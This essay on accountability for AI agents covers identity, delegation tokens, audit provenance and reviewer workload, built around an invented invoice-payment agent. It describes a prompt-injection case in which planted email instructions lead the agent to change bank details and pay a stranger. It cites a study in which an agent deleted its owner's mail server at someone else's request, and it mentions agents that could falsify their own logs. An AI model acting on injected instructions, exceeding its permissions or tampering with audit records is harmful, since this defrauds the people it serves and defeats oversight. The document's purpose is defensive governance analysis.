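# Should every AI agent have a responsible human? Provenance, accountability and orphaned agents

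## AI agents, their access and the people around them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools or other systems, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, resolve IT requests, write code and process invoices, and some agents run on a schedule. An agent can move money or delete files while nobody is watching, so the organisation that runs it has to decide who answers for it. One proposal is to give every agent a responsible human, meaning a named person who must answer for the agent, whatever title a product or rule gives that person. However, an agent can keep running after its responsible human changes jobs.

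IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's infocomm regulator, notes that there is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. It lists common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues stress that these systems decide and act with limited human supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, uses a more practical test. A system must do most of its tasks independently, which in practice means that it can choose its own tools and can write to a computer as well as read from it, so chatbots that only answer questions are excluded.

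Most current agents work in a loop. A language model reads its instructions and the results so far, then picks a next step and calls a tool, which is a function that does something outside the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or submitting a payment. The loop repeats with each new result until the model has finished the task or needs help. IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own route to a goal. An agent with read-only access to accounts cannot pay anyone, however freely it plans. If it has permission to make payments, it can empty a bank account even while following a rigid script.

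### Credentials, permissions and the directory

An agent's tools work only when other systems let the agent in, which requires a credential and a permission. A credential lets a system recognise who is calling. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines it as an object or data structure that binds an identity to an authenticator, such as a password or cryptographic key, that the holder possesses and controls. In everyday use, people call the password or key itself the credential.

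A permission is a rule about what a recognised identity may do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, breaks each access decision into four elements: who is asking, what action they want to take, on which resource, and under what conditions. For example, an accounting system might accept an agent's key, look up its permissions and find that the agent may create payments of up to €2,000 each, only in the supplier ledger. The credential and the permission can change separately. An administrator can replace the key without changing the €2,000 limit, or cut the limit to zero, in which case the agent can still log in but cannot make payments.

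Larger organisations keep track of identities in a directory, a central register of accounts for people, groups, devices and software that also records details such as department and manager. Microsoft, which sells a directory called Entra ID, describes a typical arrangement in which the human-resources system is the authority on who works at the company. The directory takes its facts about employees from that system, holds an account for each of them, and passes changes on to the applications they use. When someone joins, the company creates an account and grants access. When someone moves, for example from Sales to Marketing, it replaces their Sales access rights with Marketing ones. When someone leaves, it removes their access but may keep the identity for audits. Microsoft also sells software that automates these steps using attributes such as hire date and department.

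This process works badly for agents because they have no employment contract or last day at work, so the human-resources system never sends the signal that would close their accounts. Microsoft raises the same problem for visitors, since a company without a visitor database needs another way to tell when it can delete a visitor's account. Agents are harder to handle because visitors eventually leave. Registering an agent as an employee doesn't help either. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, partly because governance processes meant for humans can wrongly remove an agent's access.

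### Sessions and standing authority

Some agents, which Microsoft calls assistive agents, act only within a session. A person signs in and asks for something, and the agent does it with permissions the person has delegated to it. For example, a clerk might ask whether a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, and the agent would search the records. In the simplest case, the agent's authority ends when the clerk signs out.

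Other agents run on standing authority. Somebody grants the access once, and the agent uses it repeatedly with nobody signed in. Microsoft calls these autonomous agents, and in its scheme they log in under their own identities.

An agent can also borrow standing authority from a person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a help page for a product that lets employees build agents for repeated tasks, describes two ways to connect an agent to an app. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent logs in as themselves. With an "agent-owned account", every run shares one connection, which can be the builder's personal account despite the name. OpenAI recommends using a service account instead, which belongs to software rather than a person, because colleagues who use the agent might otherwise see data or take actions through the builder's account.

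Only a minority of agents seem to have identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest let agents inherit human credentials. An API key is a secret string that any program can present, so a shared key doesn't identify a particular program or person.

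The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to replace broad, long-lived access with short-lived rights for one task at a time. That limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. But an agent that runs every morning still needs a rule that grants it new rights each time, and somebody had to approve that rule.

### Dana's invoice agent

Dana, an invented employee, works in accounts payable, the department that pays a manufacturer's bills. She builds an agent that reads each invoice arriving in a shared mailbox, matches it to a supplier in the accounting system and records it. If the company already knows the supplier and the amount is under €2,000, the agent pays the invoice. It sends everything else to a clerk for approval. The agent runs every morning at six. To get it working quickly, Dana connects it to the accounting system through her own account. A year later, she moves to procurement,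 the department that chooses suppliers.

Most of this agent already exists as a product. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the details, identifies the supplier and prepares a draft. A human "agent supervisor" reviews its work and helps with uncertain cases. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent has its own user identity in the accounting software, administrators set its permissions, and users can stop its tasks at any time. The agent only drafts invoices, and a human must approve each one before it goes into the books, so Microsoft does not take Dana's last step.

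Dana's agent spends the money, so its mistakes are harder to undo. One of the failure scenarios in the Coalition for Secure AI's paper resembles her case. An attacker plants instructions in material that an invoice agent reads (a technique called prompt injection), and the agent alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments using a shared technical account. If that happened at Dana's company, the finance director could get six different answers when asking whose agent it was.

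| Role | What it involves | Who holds it before Dana moves |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Designed and built the agent | Dana |
| User | Gives the agent work or relies on its output | Dana and the payables clerks |
| Technical owner | Configures the agent and manages its credentials | Dana, though someone in IT could do it |
| Sponsor | Accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should continue to exist | Dana, because nobody chose anyone else |
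| Line manager | Supervises the employee (or, in some products, the agent) within the company hierarchy | The head of accounts payable |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use | The company |

Dana's move affects these roles unevenly. She will always be the agent's creator, but she stops being a user the day she moves. She may stay technical owner for months because nobody removes her. Whether she should remain sponsor is debatable. She understands the agent better than anyone, but she no longer has a say in how the company pays its bills, and many companies would not want a person who picks suppliers to help pay them. Her new line manager, the head of procurement, may never have heard of the agent.

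Some products split these roles. In Microsoft's scheme, the technical owner edits an agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed and can disable it, but cannot change its settings. A manager can request access for an agent but cannot modify or delete it. The split lets someone from the business side take responsibility for an agent without having an administrator's powers.

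The word "owner" blurs these distinctions because people use it for different roles. Microsoft uses it for a technical administrator, which can be another piece of software. OpenAI uses it for the workspace member who can edit an agent, decide who else may use it, and delete it. In a PwC Singapore case included in IMDA's framework, the "use case owner" of a report-drafting system is the person accountable for its responsible use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, uses "owner" for the entity that an agent belongs to, which keeps it running and can shut it down. Dana's company could therefore give the finance director four different answers, one for each sense of "owner".

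### Three ties that "owner" runs together

An agent has three separate ties to the people around it. The permission tie links it to the person whose access it uses, and the control tie links it to whoever may change or stop it. The accountability tie links it to whoever must answer for it by explaining what it did, correcting it and bearing the consequences. When Dana first switches her agent on, all three ties lead to her, so "it's Dana's agent" is an adequate description. Later, the ties may no longer all lead to the same person.

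Suppose the directory correctly removes Dana's access to the supplier ledger after her move. The agent was relying on that access, so the next morning the accounting system rejects its payments. Dana can still open and edit the agent, and the company's register of agents still lists her name. Only the permission tie between them is gone, and the company will probably first notice when a supplier calls about a late payment.

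The control tie can also end while the others remain. Suppose IT removes Dana's right to edit or stop the agent, but she keeps her ledger access because nobody connected the accounting system to the directory. Payments continue through her account, and the register still names her. She must answer for an agent she can stop only by asking IT to block her own account.

The person formally in control of an agent may also not control it in practice. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper reports that people tended to treat the owner as responsible, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to the owner. It leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the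 agent.

If the company tells Dana she is no longer responsible for payables, removes her name from the register and appoints nobody else, then nobody is accountable for the agent, and security staff would call it orphaned. The agent still pays through Dana's account, and she could still log in and switch it off, but doing so is no longer anyone's job.

Dias Ferreira similarly distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for someone, from its ownership. Revoking the mandate withdraws the agent's right to act for that person, but the software may keep running until its owner switches it off. The two powers can belong to different parties, as when a customer holds the mandate over an agent that a vendor runs. In his account, responsibility follows the mandate to whoever the agent acts for, and falls to the owner when there is no mandate. This is simpler than what happens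 in real companies, which can quickly change access and control without deciding who answers for the agent. That is a reason to treat accountability as a separate relationship.

### Four possible answers

The company could require a named person for every agent. In the strictest version, a hard tie, an agent may exist only while a particular named person is attached to it. Dana's employer would then have to either find a successor before she moved or switch the agent off.

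It could make a team or a role responsible instead, such as the accounts payable team or whoever heads accounts payable at the time. The record would then not need to change when Dana moved. Microsoft accepts certain kinds of group as sponsors, and IMDA would tie an agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". If a supervising agent is named, someone still has to answer for that agent.

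Alternatively, the organisation alone could be accountable for the agent. The company would answer to its suppliers, its bank and the courts for every payment, without naming a responsible person inside the company. The law gives this some support, because a company can hold rights and duties and, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an AI agent has no legal personhood. IMDA also says that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, though it says the same of the humans who oversee those agents.

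The last possibility is that an agent has an account and permissions but nobody is named as responsible for it. This can happen without a company choosing it. Microsoft notes that it doesn't enforce sponsorship for its traditional service principals, the accounts it designed for conventional software. Dias Ferreira allows for a related case in theory, an autonomous agent that acts on no one's behalf, but still requires that agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

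## Tracing an agent's action back to a person

Suppose Dana's agent sends €1,840 to pay a supplier at 6:02 one morning. A week later the supplier calls to say the money never arrived, and the company discovers that it went to a stranger's account. To find out why, the finance director has to work backwards from the payment, using whatever the company's systems recorded at the time.

That trail is the agent's provenance, the record of where it came from, who authorised it and what led to each action. Different systems record different parts of it. The tool Dana used to build the agent records its origin, including who created it and with what instructions. The login server, which issues credentials, holds evidence of who authorised it. The cause of a particular payment must come from logs written during the run by the agent's software and the systems it calls. If those logs are poor, a company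 with a perfect register can establish that Dana built the agent, but not why it paid a stranger.

Under *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework, each log entry should identify whoever is behind the request, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority for using it and the rules that the system checked. For the €1,840 payment, the entry would list Dana, the invoice agent as both planner and executor, the payment function, Dana's permission to pay suppliers and the €2,000 limit.

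All of that could be correct and the entry would still look normal, because the company knew the supplier and the amount was under the limit. The trouble started earlier, when the agent read an email with planted instructions and replaced the supplier's bank details. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats harm as the product of a sequence of steps. Its audit trail has to preserve, in order, what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which human it consulted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a log format for calls between agents in which every step carries the job's number and the number of the step that called it. An auditor can use these numbers to trace the payment back to the email.

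An agent that can edit its own log can falsify the record used to trace its actions to a person. A common protection is a hash chain. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Anyone who controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint, so a copy has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, quotes the head of an identity-security company calling for the same safeguard.

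### One payment in two logs

How much the accounting system can record depends on how the agent logs in. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two arrangements. Usually called RFC 8693, it is an internet standard that extends OAuth 2.0, the system behind the prompts that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Under impersonation, an agent acts with a person's credentials, so the record shows only the person. Under delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with authority a person has granted, and the record shows both.

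| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 06:02 | 06:02 |
| Acting identity | Dana | Invoice agent |
| On behalf of | Blank | Dana |
| Action | Paid supplier €1,840 | Paid supplier €1,840 |
| Account to block in an emergency | Dana's | The agent's |

Dana connected her agent through her own account, so her company has the log in the middle column. Jones and colleagues write that an impersonator is "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights it receives. An investigator might guess from the time of a payment that software made it. But if Dana also pays some invoices by hand, her payments and the agent's appear in a single list, and she has no easy way to prove that a bad one wasn't hers. With delegation, the company can find everything the agent did and revoke its access without revoking Dana's.

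Impersonation seems to be common. Stojan reports figures from a Cloud Security Alliance research note in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. These figures are rough, because the note is, by its own description, AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and it combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. Otsuka and colleagues partly blame the login standards, which are built around a human user. A company that applies plain OAuth to agents ends up either replaying the user's token or handing out broad, fixed keys.

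### Inside a delegation token

A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a login server issues to a program to show to other systems. Under RFC 8693, a program can trade its tokens for a new one. To get a delegation token, the invoice agent's software sends the login server a subject token, which represents Dana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both and, if company policy allows, issues a token that combines them. If the software sends only Dana's token, delegation is impossible and the agent can only impersonate her.

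Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "exp": 1796105400,
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Each line is a claim. The issuer ("iss") is the login server, and the audience ("aud") is the system that should accept the token. The expiry ("exp") is a time in seconds, here ten past six on 1 December 2026. The scope limits what the holder may do. The subject ("sub") is Dana, whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent as the actor. A related claim, "may_act", can be added to Dana's own token beforehand to mark the invoice agent as eligible to act for her.

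Dana is asleep at six in the morning, so the software must rely on permission she gave earlier. The standard lets a login server issue a refresh token, a credential that a program can keep and exchange for fresh access when the user is away. Dana's name can therefore appear in the subject line every morning for a year, although she approved the connection once and may not have looked at the agent since.

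Now suppose that the invoice agent passes approved invoices to a separate payment agent. The payment agent receives the token above and exchanges it for one of its own, which still has Dana as its subject but has a longer "act" claim:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues require a receiving system to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, such as Dana's identity, the scope and the expiry. They call the nested names "informational only". The accounting system may therefore refuse a payment because Dana lacks the right to make it or because the payment agent isn't trusted, but not because the invoice agent is named further inside. An auditor can still use that name afterwards.

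The exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If IT cancels the token that the payment agent traded in, the new one may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass cancellations on. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits the damage it can do in the meantime.

Developers don't all read the standard in the same way. Red Hat, a software company, published a demonstration for AI agents that it says follows RFC 8693, but the demonstration puts the agent in the subject line and the human in the innermost "act" claim. Under the standard, that token means the human is working for the agent. The demonstration also uses every name in the chain for access decisions, which the standard forbids. The motive is sensible, since it ensures that each further agent can reduce the access but never add to it. In the example, Bob may see finance and administration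 files and his agent may see finance and engineering files, so the agent gets only finance files when working for Bob. The standard permits that calculation for the user and the current agent, but not for agents further back.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards, try to remove the confusion. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would have every token record separately which application is registered, who gave the authority and who is using it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits nested names but has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain from one exchange to the next. It proposes a weaker fix, in which readers trust the login server's account of the chain, and a stronger one, in which each agent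 signs its own step. Because both documents are still drafts, companies cannot yet assume that other people's systems will support them.

### Credentials that carry a person's signature

Under RFC 8693, the login server certifies the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the person sign it instead. The aim is to let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has permission for the action.

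South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. OpenID Connect already supplies an ID token with information about the human user, and they add two more. An agent-ID token describes the agent, and can include its capabilities and known limits. A delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including fingerprints of their contents, so nobody can attach Dana's approval to a different agent unnoticed. It should also have an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn it, and it can include the limits of the task and an address for audit records. Before issuing it, Dana would log in to the identity provider and register the agent there so outsiders could look it up.

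The description of an agent matters, as well as the name of the human responsible for it. In one example, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that do not mention its limits. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full file, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use everything in the file. If the credentials had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

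Dana's signature would be better evidence of her consent than a server's statement, but it is only as reliable as the identity behind it, and the proposal accepts anything from an email account to a much stronger digital identity. The signature is also tied to Dana rather than to the job of running accounts payable. When she changes jobs, the token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, and her successor has to sign a new one.

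Later proposals extend the idea. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for agent identity and chains of delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding an agent's actions to a human for a limited period. It adds fingerprints of the model and its behaviour, because somebody could keep the credential but swap the model. The threats its system should defeat include an owner who later denies responsibility.

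*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) focuses on jobs that pass through several agents. A token records the human who approved the job and the approved purpose. Each agent then adds an entry with the time and a summary of what it did. The signature on each entry covers the original approval and every earlier entry, so removing or altering an entry invalidates the later ones. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can check the whole chain offline. If an attacker's planted instruction makes an agent act outside the chain, the action can be detected because its entry is missing.

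HDP's first version signs every entry with the issuer's key, so a signature doesn't prove that a particular agent took part. An agent fooled by an attacker can also add a validly signed entry with a misleading summary. Dalugoda says that HDP keeps a record and leaves enforcement to other software. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, which suits a one-off job better than a daily invoice run, for which a person or other software would have to renew the approval each day.

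### Where the trail breaks

When programs share a key, tracing fails at the first step because the key doesn't identify which program made a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers such a call more dangerous than one with no login, because it passes every check and looks legitimate. The paper cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, and infers that accountability is absent in about three quarters of deployments. That inference is too strong, because a company that can trace its agents everywhere except one old system would also fall outside the 28%.

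An agent shared by many people, such as a helpdesk agent for forty clerks, might have its own account and excellent logs. But if every request runs through that account, the logs won't show which clerk asked for what. Delegation tokens can fix this by naming the clerk behind each request. They help less if the agent has a memory. One clerk might tell it to treat a supplier's new bank details as confirmed, and the agent might use those details a week later to pay another clerk's invoice. The token for that payment would name only the second clerk.

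Actions are also harder to trace to a person when agents call other agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every system in such a chain verify the authorisation back to the original human. *SARC* describes an everyday example in which a workflow condenses the output of several agents into a note that "the agent decided" something, so nobody can tell whether an agent followed a delegated instruction or made the choice itself. Jobs that split and rejoin are even harder to trace. If three agents check an invoice in parallel and a fourth combines their answers, the history branches and rejoins, whereas nested claims form a single line. Prasad and colleagues explicitly leave merging branches out of their draft.

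Even accurate logs can fail to link up when two systems use different rules for what counts as the same agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) analyses this problem for record systems in general. One example is a version number that changes with every edit, so that software treats two texts as different although the official rules treat them as one. Dana's company could make the same mistake by giving her agent a new identifier whenever someone adjusts its instructions. A search for the current identifier would then miss last year's approval, which was recorded under an older one.

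A company can require its own agents to register, but it has little power over agents that arrive from outside, such as a customer's shopping assistant, and few of these prove who they are. Arkose Labs, a security company, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate between July and September 2026 carried no verified disclosure of identity. According to *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026), the other 2.3% had a verified signature under Web Bot Auth, a cryptographic standard that lets a website confirm which agent product sent a request. The data came from logins, registrations, checkouts, password resets and one-time passcodes on the sites of Arkose's customers. Arkose published only shares and multiples, not the number of sessions.

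"Legitimate" is Arkose's own judgement. Arkose identifies agents by a session's behaviour and the software it runs in. It counts only named agent products as AI agents and classes all other automation as bots. The overall percentage also depends heavily on which products are popular. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale, so it probably accounted for only about 3% of the legitimate total. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse, whose sessions grew more than thirtyfold in September, appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser.

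Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in the result. It sells fraud and bot prevention, has Meta as a customer, and markets a product that it says judges intent by behaviour instead of identity. That product is easier to sell if agents rarely identify themselves. This doesn't make the figure wrong, and signatures are easier to count than intentions, but the figure is based on one vendor's view of its own customers' traffic.

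The 2.3% figure is misleading in both directions about whether an action can be traced to a person. Even the agents that signed are not fully traceable. Arkose's chief executive told Hinton that a signature identifies the company that operates the agent, but doesn't establish who the user is or whether they approved the action. On the other hand, an unsigned agent that logs in to a customer's account leaves the customer's name in the shop's logs, which is another case of impersonation. A name that an agent merely declares is weak evidence of who is behind it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 414,210 visits to one marketplace by bots that posed as AI agents while trying out stolen passwords.

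### Whether provenance needs a human owner

People who want a named owner for every agent often argue that without one, nobody can trace what the agent did. Red Hat's demonstration applies this idea strictly, refusing any request from an agent that has no user behind it. The worry is reasonable, because a trail that ends at a piece of software leads to something that cannot explain its actions or repay lost money.

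But an agent can leave a full trail without a current owner. Suppose Dana's agent had its own account, and the logs held every email it read, every change it made and every payment, along with the finance committee's dated decision to approve the agent. An investigator could reconstruct the theft from those records even if the committee had since disbanded. RFC 8693 allows for a party that acts on its own behalf, with neither delegation nor impersonation, though whether agents should hold their own permissions is a separate question. For provenance, the company needs a record of the human decision that started the agent, but the people who made that decision don't have to still be in their jobs.

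Conversely, an agent can have a full trail and still have no one to answer for it. If Dana's company had used delegation from the start, the log would show her name for every payment, including those made after she moved to procurement. That would accurately record whose authority the agent was using, but the finance director who called her about the missing €1,840 would reach someone who approved the connection long ago and no longer has any say over payables.

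An owner's name in a register doesn't establish the cause of an action either. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to measure cause separately. They define the contribution of a party *p* to a harm ω, given the sequence of events τ, as

κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with that party's relevant decisions taken out. Suppose an engineer in IT had removed a check on changed bank details, and the company replays the morning's run many times. The money goes astray in 90% of the replays as things stood, and in 10% with the check restored, so the engineer's contribution is 0.8. The register, meanwhile, lists the head of accounts payable, who took the agent over the day before and changed nothing. Taking out her decisions leaves the figure at 90%, so her contribution is zero.

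Hu and colleagues then assign responsibility in proportion to this contribution, but only to parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign the rest to institutions that could have closed the gap and failed to. They accept that nobody can observe κ directly and that investigators would have to estimate it from logs, replays and controlled tests. Their method also needs a list of who developed, deployed or maintained each component, so it depends on several names, and recording only a single owner would leave out the engineer. The head of accounts payable may still have to explain the loss and put it right, but she has that duty because of her position, not because of anything in the log.

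Checking an agent's authority each time it acts could close some of the gap between old approvals and present responsibility. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up an agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human delegates, confirms that the information is fresh and checks the spending limits before issuing a single-use credential. If that record tied the right to approve payments to Dana's job in accounts payable, her agent's first payment after her move would fail. The company would then have to find someone else with authority to approve payments and ask whether that person was also willing to answer for the agent.

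## What a responsible human can answer for

Suppose the finance director makes the head of accounts payable responsible for Dana's agent the day before it sends €1,840 to a stranger. When the supplier calls, somebody has to find out what happened and fix it, somebody may deserve blame, and somebody still owes the supplier the money. These can be three different parties.

Accountability comes with the role, so the head of accounts payable must explain the loss, put it right and bear any consequences. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. After one day in charge, the head of accounts payable hardly meets either condition, but the engineer who removed the check on changed bank details might meet both. Liability is the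 legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Here it falls on the company, which normally still owes the supplier after paying a thief.

People can be accountable for things that were not their fault. A ship's captain has to explain why the ship ran aground even if she was asleep at the time, and an inquiry may find that she did nothing wrong. The argument for giving every agent a named human relies mainly on accountability in this sense. It has four premises:

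1. When an agent does harm, someone must explain what happened and repair it.
2. If only the company answers for the agent, nobody inside the company has to do this.
3. The person whom the company names will have the knowledge, authority and time to do it.
4. People take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result.

The argument could still hold if the last premise were false, because a person who is no more careful than before can still explain and repair a loss. It depends much more on the claim about knowledge, authority and time. If that claim is false, the company has only entered a name in a register.

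### Someone has to explain and repair the harm

An agent can provide a log of its actions and a fluent account of its reasons, but it can't repay the supplier. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a person has to check the agent's account against other evidence.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a well-known objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns can change its behaviour while in use, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so blaming either of them would be unfair. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is properly responsible for some of the harms they cause.

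Dana's position resembles the one Matthias describes. She wrote the agent's instructions, but another company trained the model, and she couldn't have predicted how it would respond to one particular email.

One reply is that she didn't need to predict the email. Prompt injection is a familiar attack, so anyone who lets an agent read strangers' messages, change bank details and make payments is taking a foreseeable risk. People chose that combination of permissions and could have chosen a safer one. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because some failures will surprise even a careful expert.

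The other reply is that Matthias's gap concerns blame, and a person can accept a duty to explain and repair harm she didn't foresee. It is fair to ask the head of accounts payable to investigate on her second day, even though it would be unfair to call her careless. The reply works less well for the part of accountability that involves bearing consequences, because dismissing her would take away her livelihood and so needs much stronger grounds than asking her to spend a few afternoons investigating. An organisation can reasonably ask whoever holds the role for an explanation, but it should punish only people who had some control over the outcome.

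### Why the company's name may not be enough

If the company alone is accountable, the supplier will probably get its money. But accounts payable may think the agent belongs to IT, while IT thinks it belongs to Dana, and the agent will run again at six the next morning even if they haven't settled whose it is.

A British parliamentary commission made a similar complaint about banks in 2013. It found that senior bankers had avoided accountability for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the UK's banking regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, cites the commission's conclusion that nobody is accountable unless a particular individual is.

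But harm from an agent often results from many people's work, and naming one person can excuse the others. IMDA divides the duties among several groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may see, product teams build and test them, security staff set the baseline protections, and users report faults. At Dana's company, the loss depended on her decision to connect a mailbox to a payment system, the engineer's decision to remove a check, and whatever process allowed both.

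The named person's job can be to get explanations from the people who hold those duties and make sure somebody repairs the damage. She doesn't have to take over all the duties herself. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly says that in banks, individual accountability complements the board's responsibility and doesn't replace it.

Still, the premise is too strong. Many companies fix problems without having named anyone in advance, and a team with a duty rota might fix them faster than one busy manager. The more defensible claim is that someone inside the company must have the job before anything goes wrong. That supports assigning responsibility in advance, but a further argument is needed to show that it must always go to one individual.

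### Knowledge, authority and time

The person a company makes responsible for an agent may know the business but not the software, or the reverse, and may have no power to stop the agent. Both problems have fairly simple remedies, such as training for the first and an off switch for the second. Giving that person enough time to oversee the agent is harder, because a company can create agents more easily than it can add managers.

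Suppose the head of accounts payable is responsible for 40 agents and reviews each one for 15 minutes a week. That takes 10 hours, a quarter of a 40-hour week. If she can spare only two hours, she can review eight agents, and the other 32 go unreviewed even though she is still named as responsible for them.

Even 15 minutes doesn't allow much scrutiny. Suppose the invoice agent makes 300 payments a week. She could give each payment three seconds, or check a random sample of 15 for a minute each. The chance that her sample includes the one payment that went to a stranger is 15/300, or 5%. Sampling works better for repeated errors. If 1% of payments go wrong, the chance that she sees at least one bad payment in a given week is

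1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

so on average the fault would run for about seven weeks before a bad payment appeared in her sample.

She might then fail to notice it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and the students using it followed that advice an average of 3.92 times.

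With the aid, the same students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall instead of 84, but they were much worse at catching the aid's failures. An agent's responsible human has to catch that kind of failure. We can't estimate from a simulation with students how often a finance manager would miss a bad payment, but the result suggests that warning her that the agent is fallible won't be enough.

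IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent once an organisation has many. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, and regular checks on the human reviewers. If a reviewer almost never rejects anything, or responds very quickly, she may be approving requests without reading them. A low rejection rate could also mean the agent makes few mistakes. A company could tell the difference by planting a few known errors and counting how many she catches.

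These measures let one person cover more agents. Suppose only four of the 40 can move money. The head of accounts payable could spend an hour a week on each of those and 15 minutes every four weeks on each of the other 36. The total is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 hours a week, and the agents that can do the most damage get four times as much attention as before.

A fixed limit on the number of agents per person is therefore a poor rule. It treats a search tool and a payment agent as equal burdens. A limit on hours makes more sense:

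*f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*t*ₙ ≤ *H*

Here *f* is the number of times an agent needs review each week, *t* is the time one review takes, and *H* is the time the person actually has for reviews each week. *H* should leave room for incidents, since dealing with one stolen payment could use up a week's review time in a morning.

A company that ignores this limit may be worse off than if it had named nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of those who built it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot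 disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation that they rarely had to practise. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although the design of the automation had contributed to them.

The manager with 40 agents is in a similar position. Her company can show an auditor a register with a name beside every agent. If an agent loses money, the company can discipline her without asking who gave her 40 agents and two hours a week, so the register protects the executives who made that decision.

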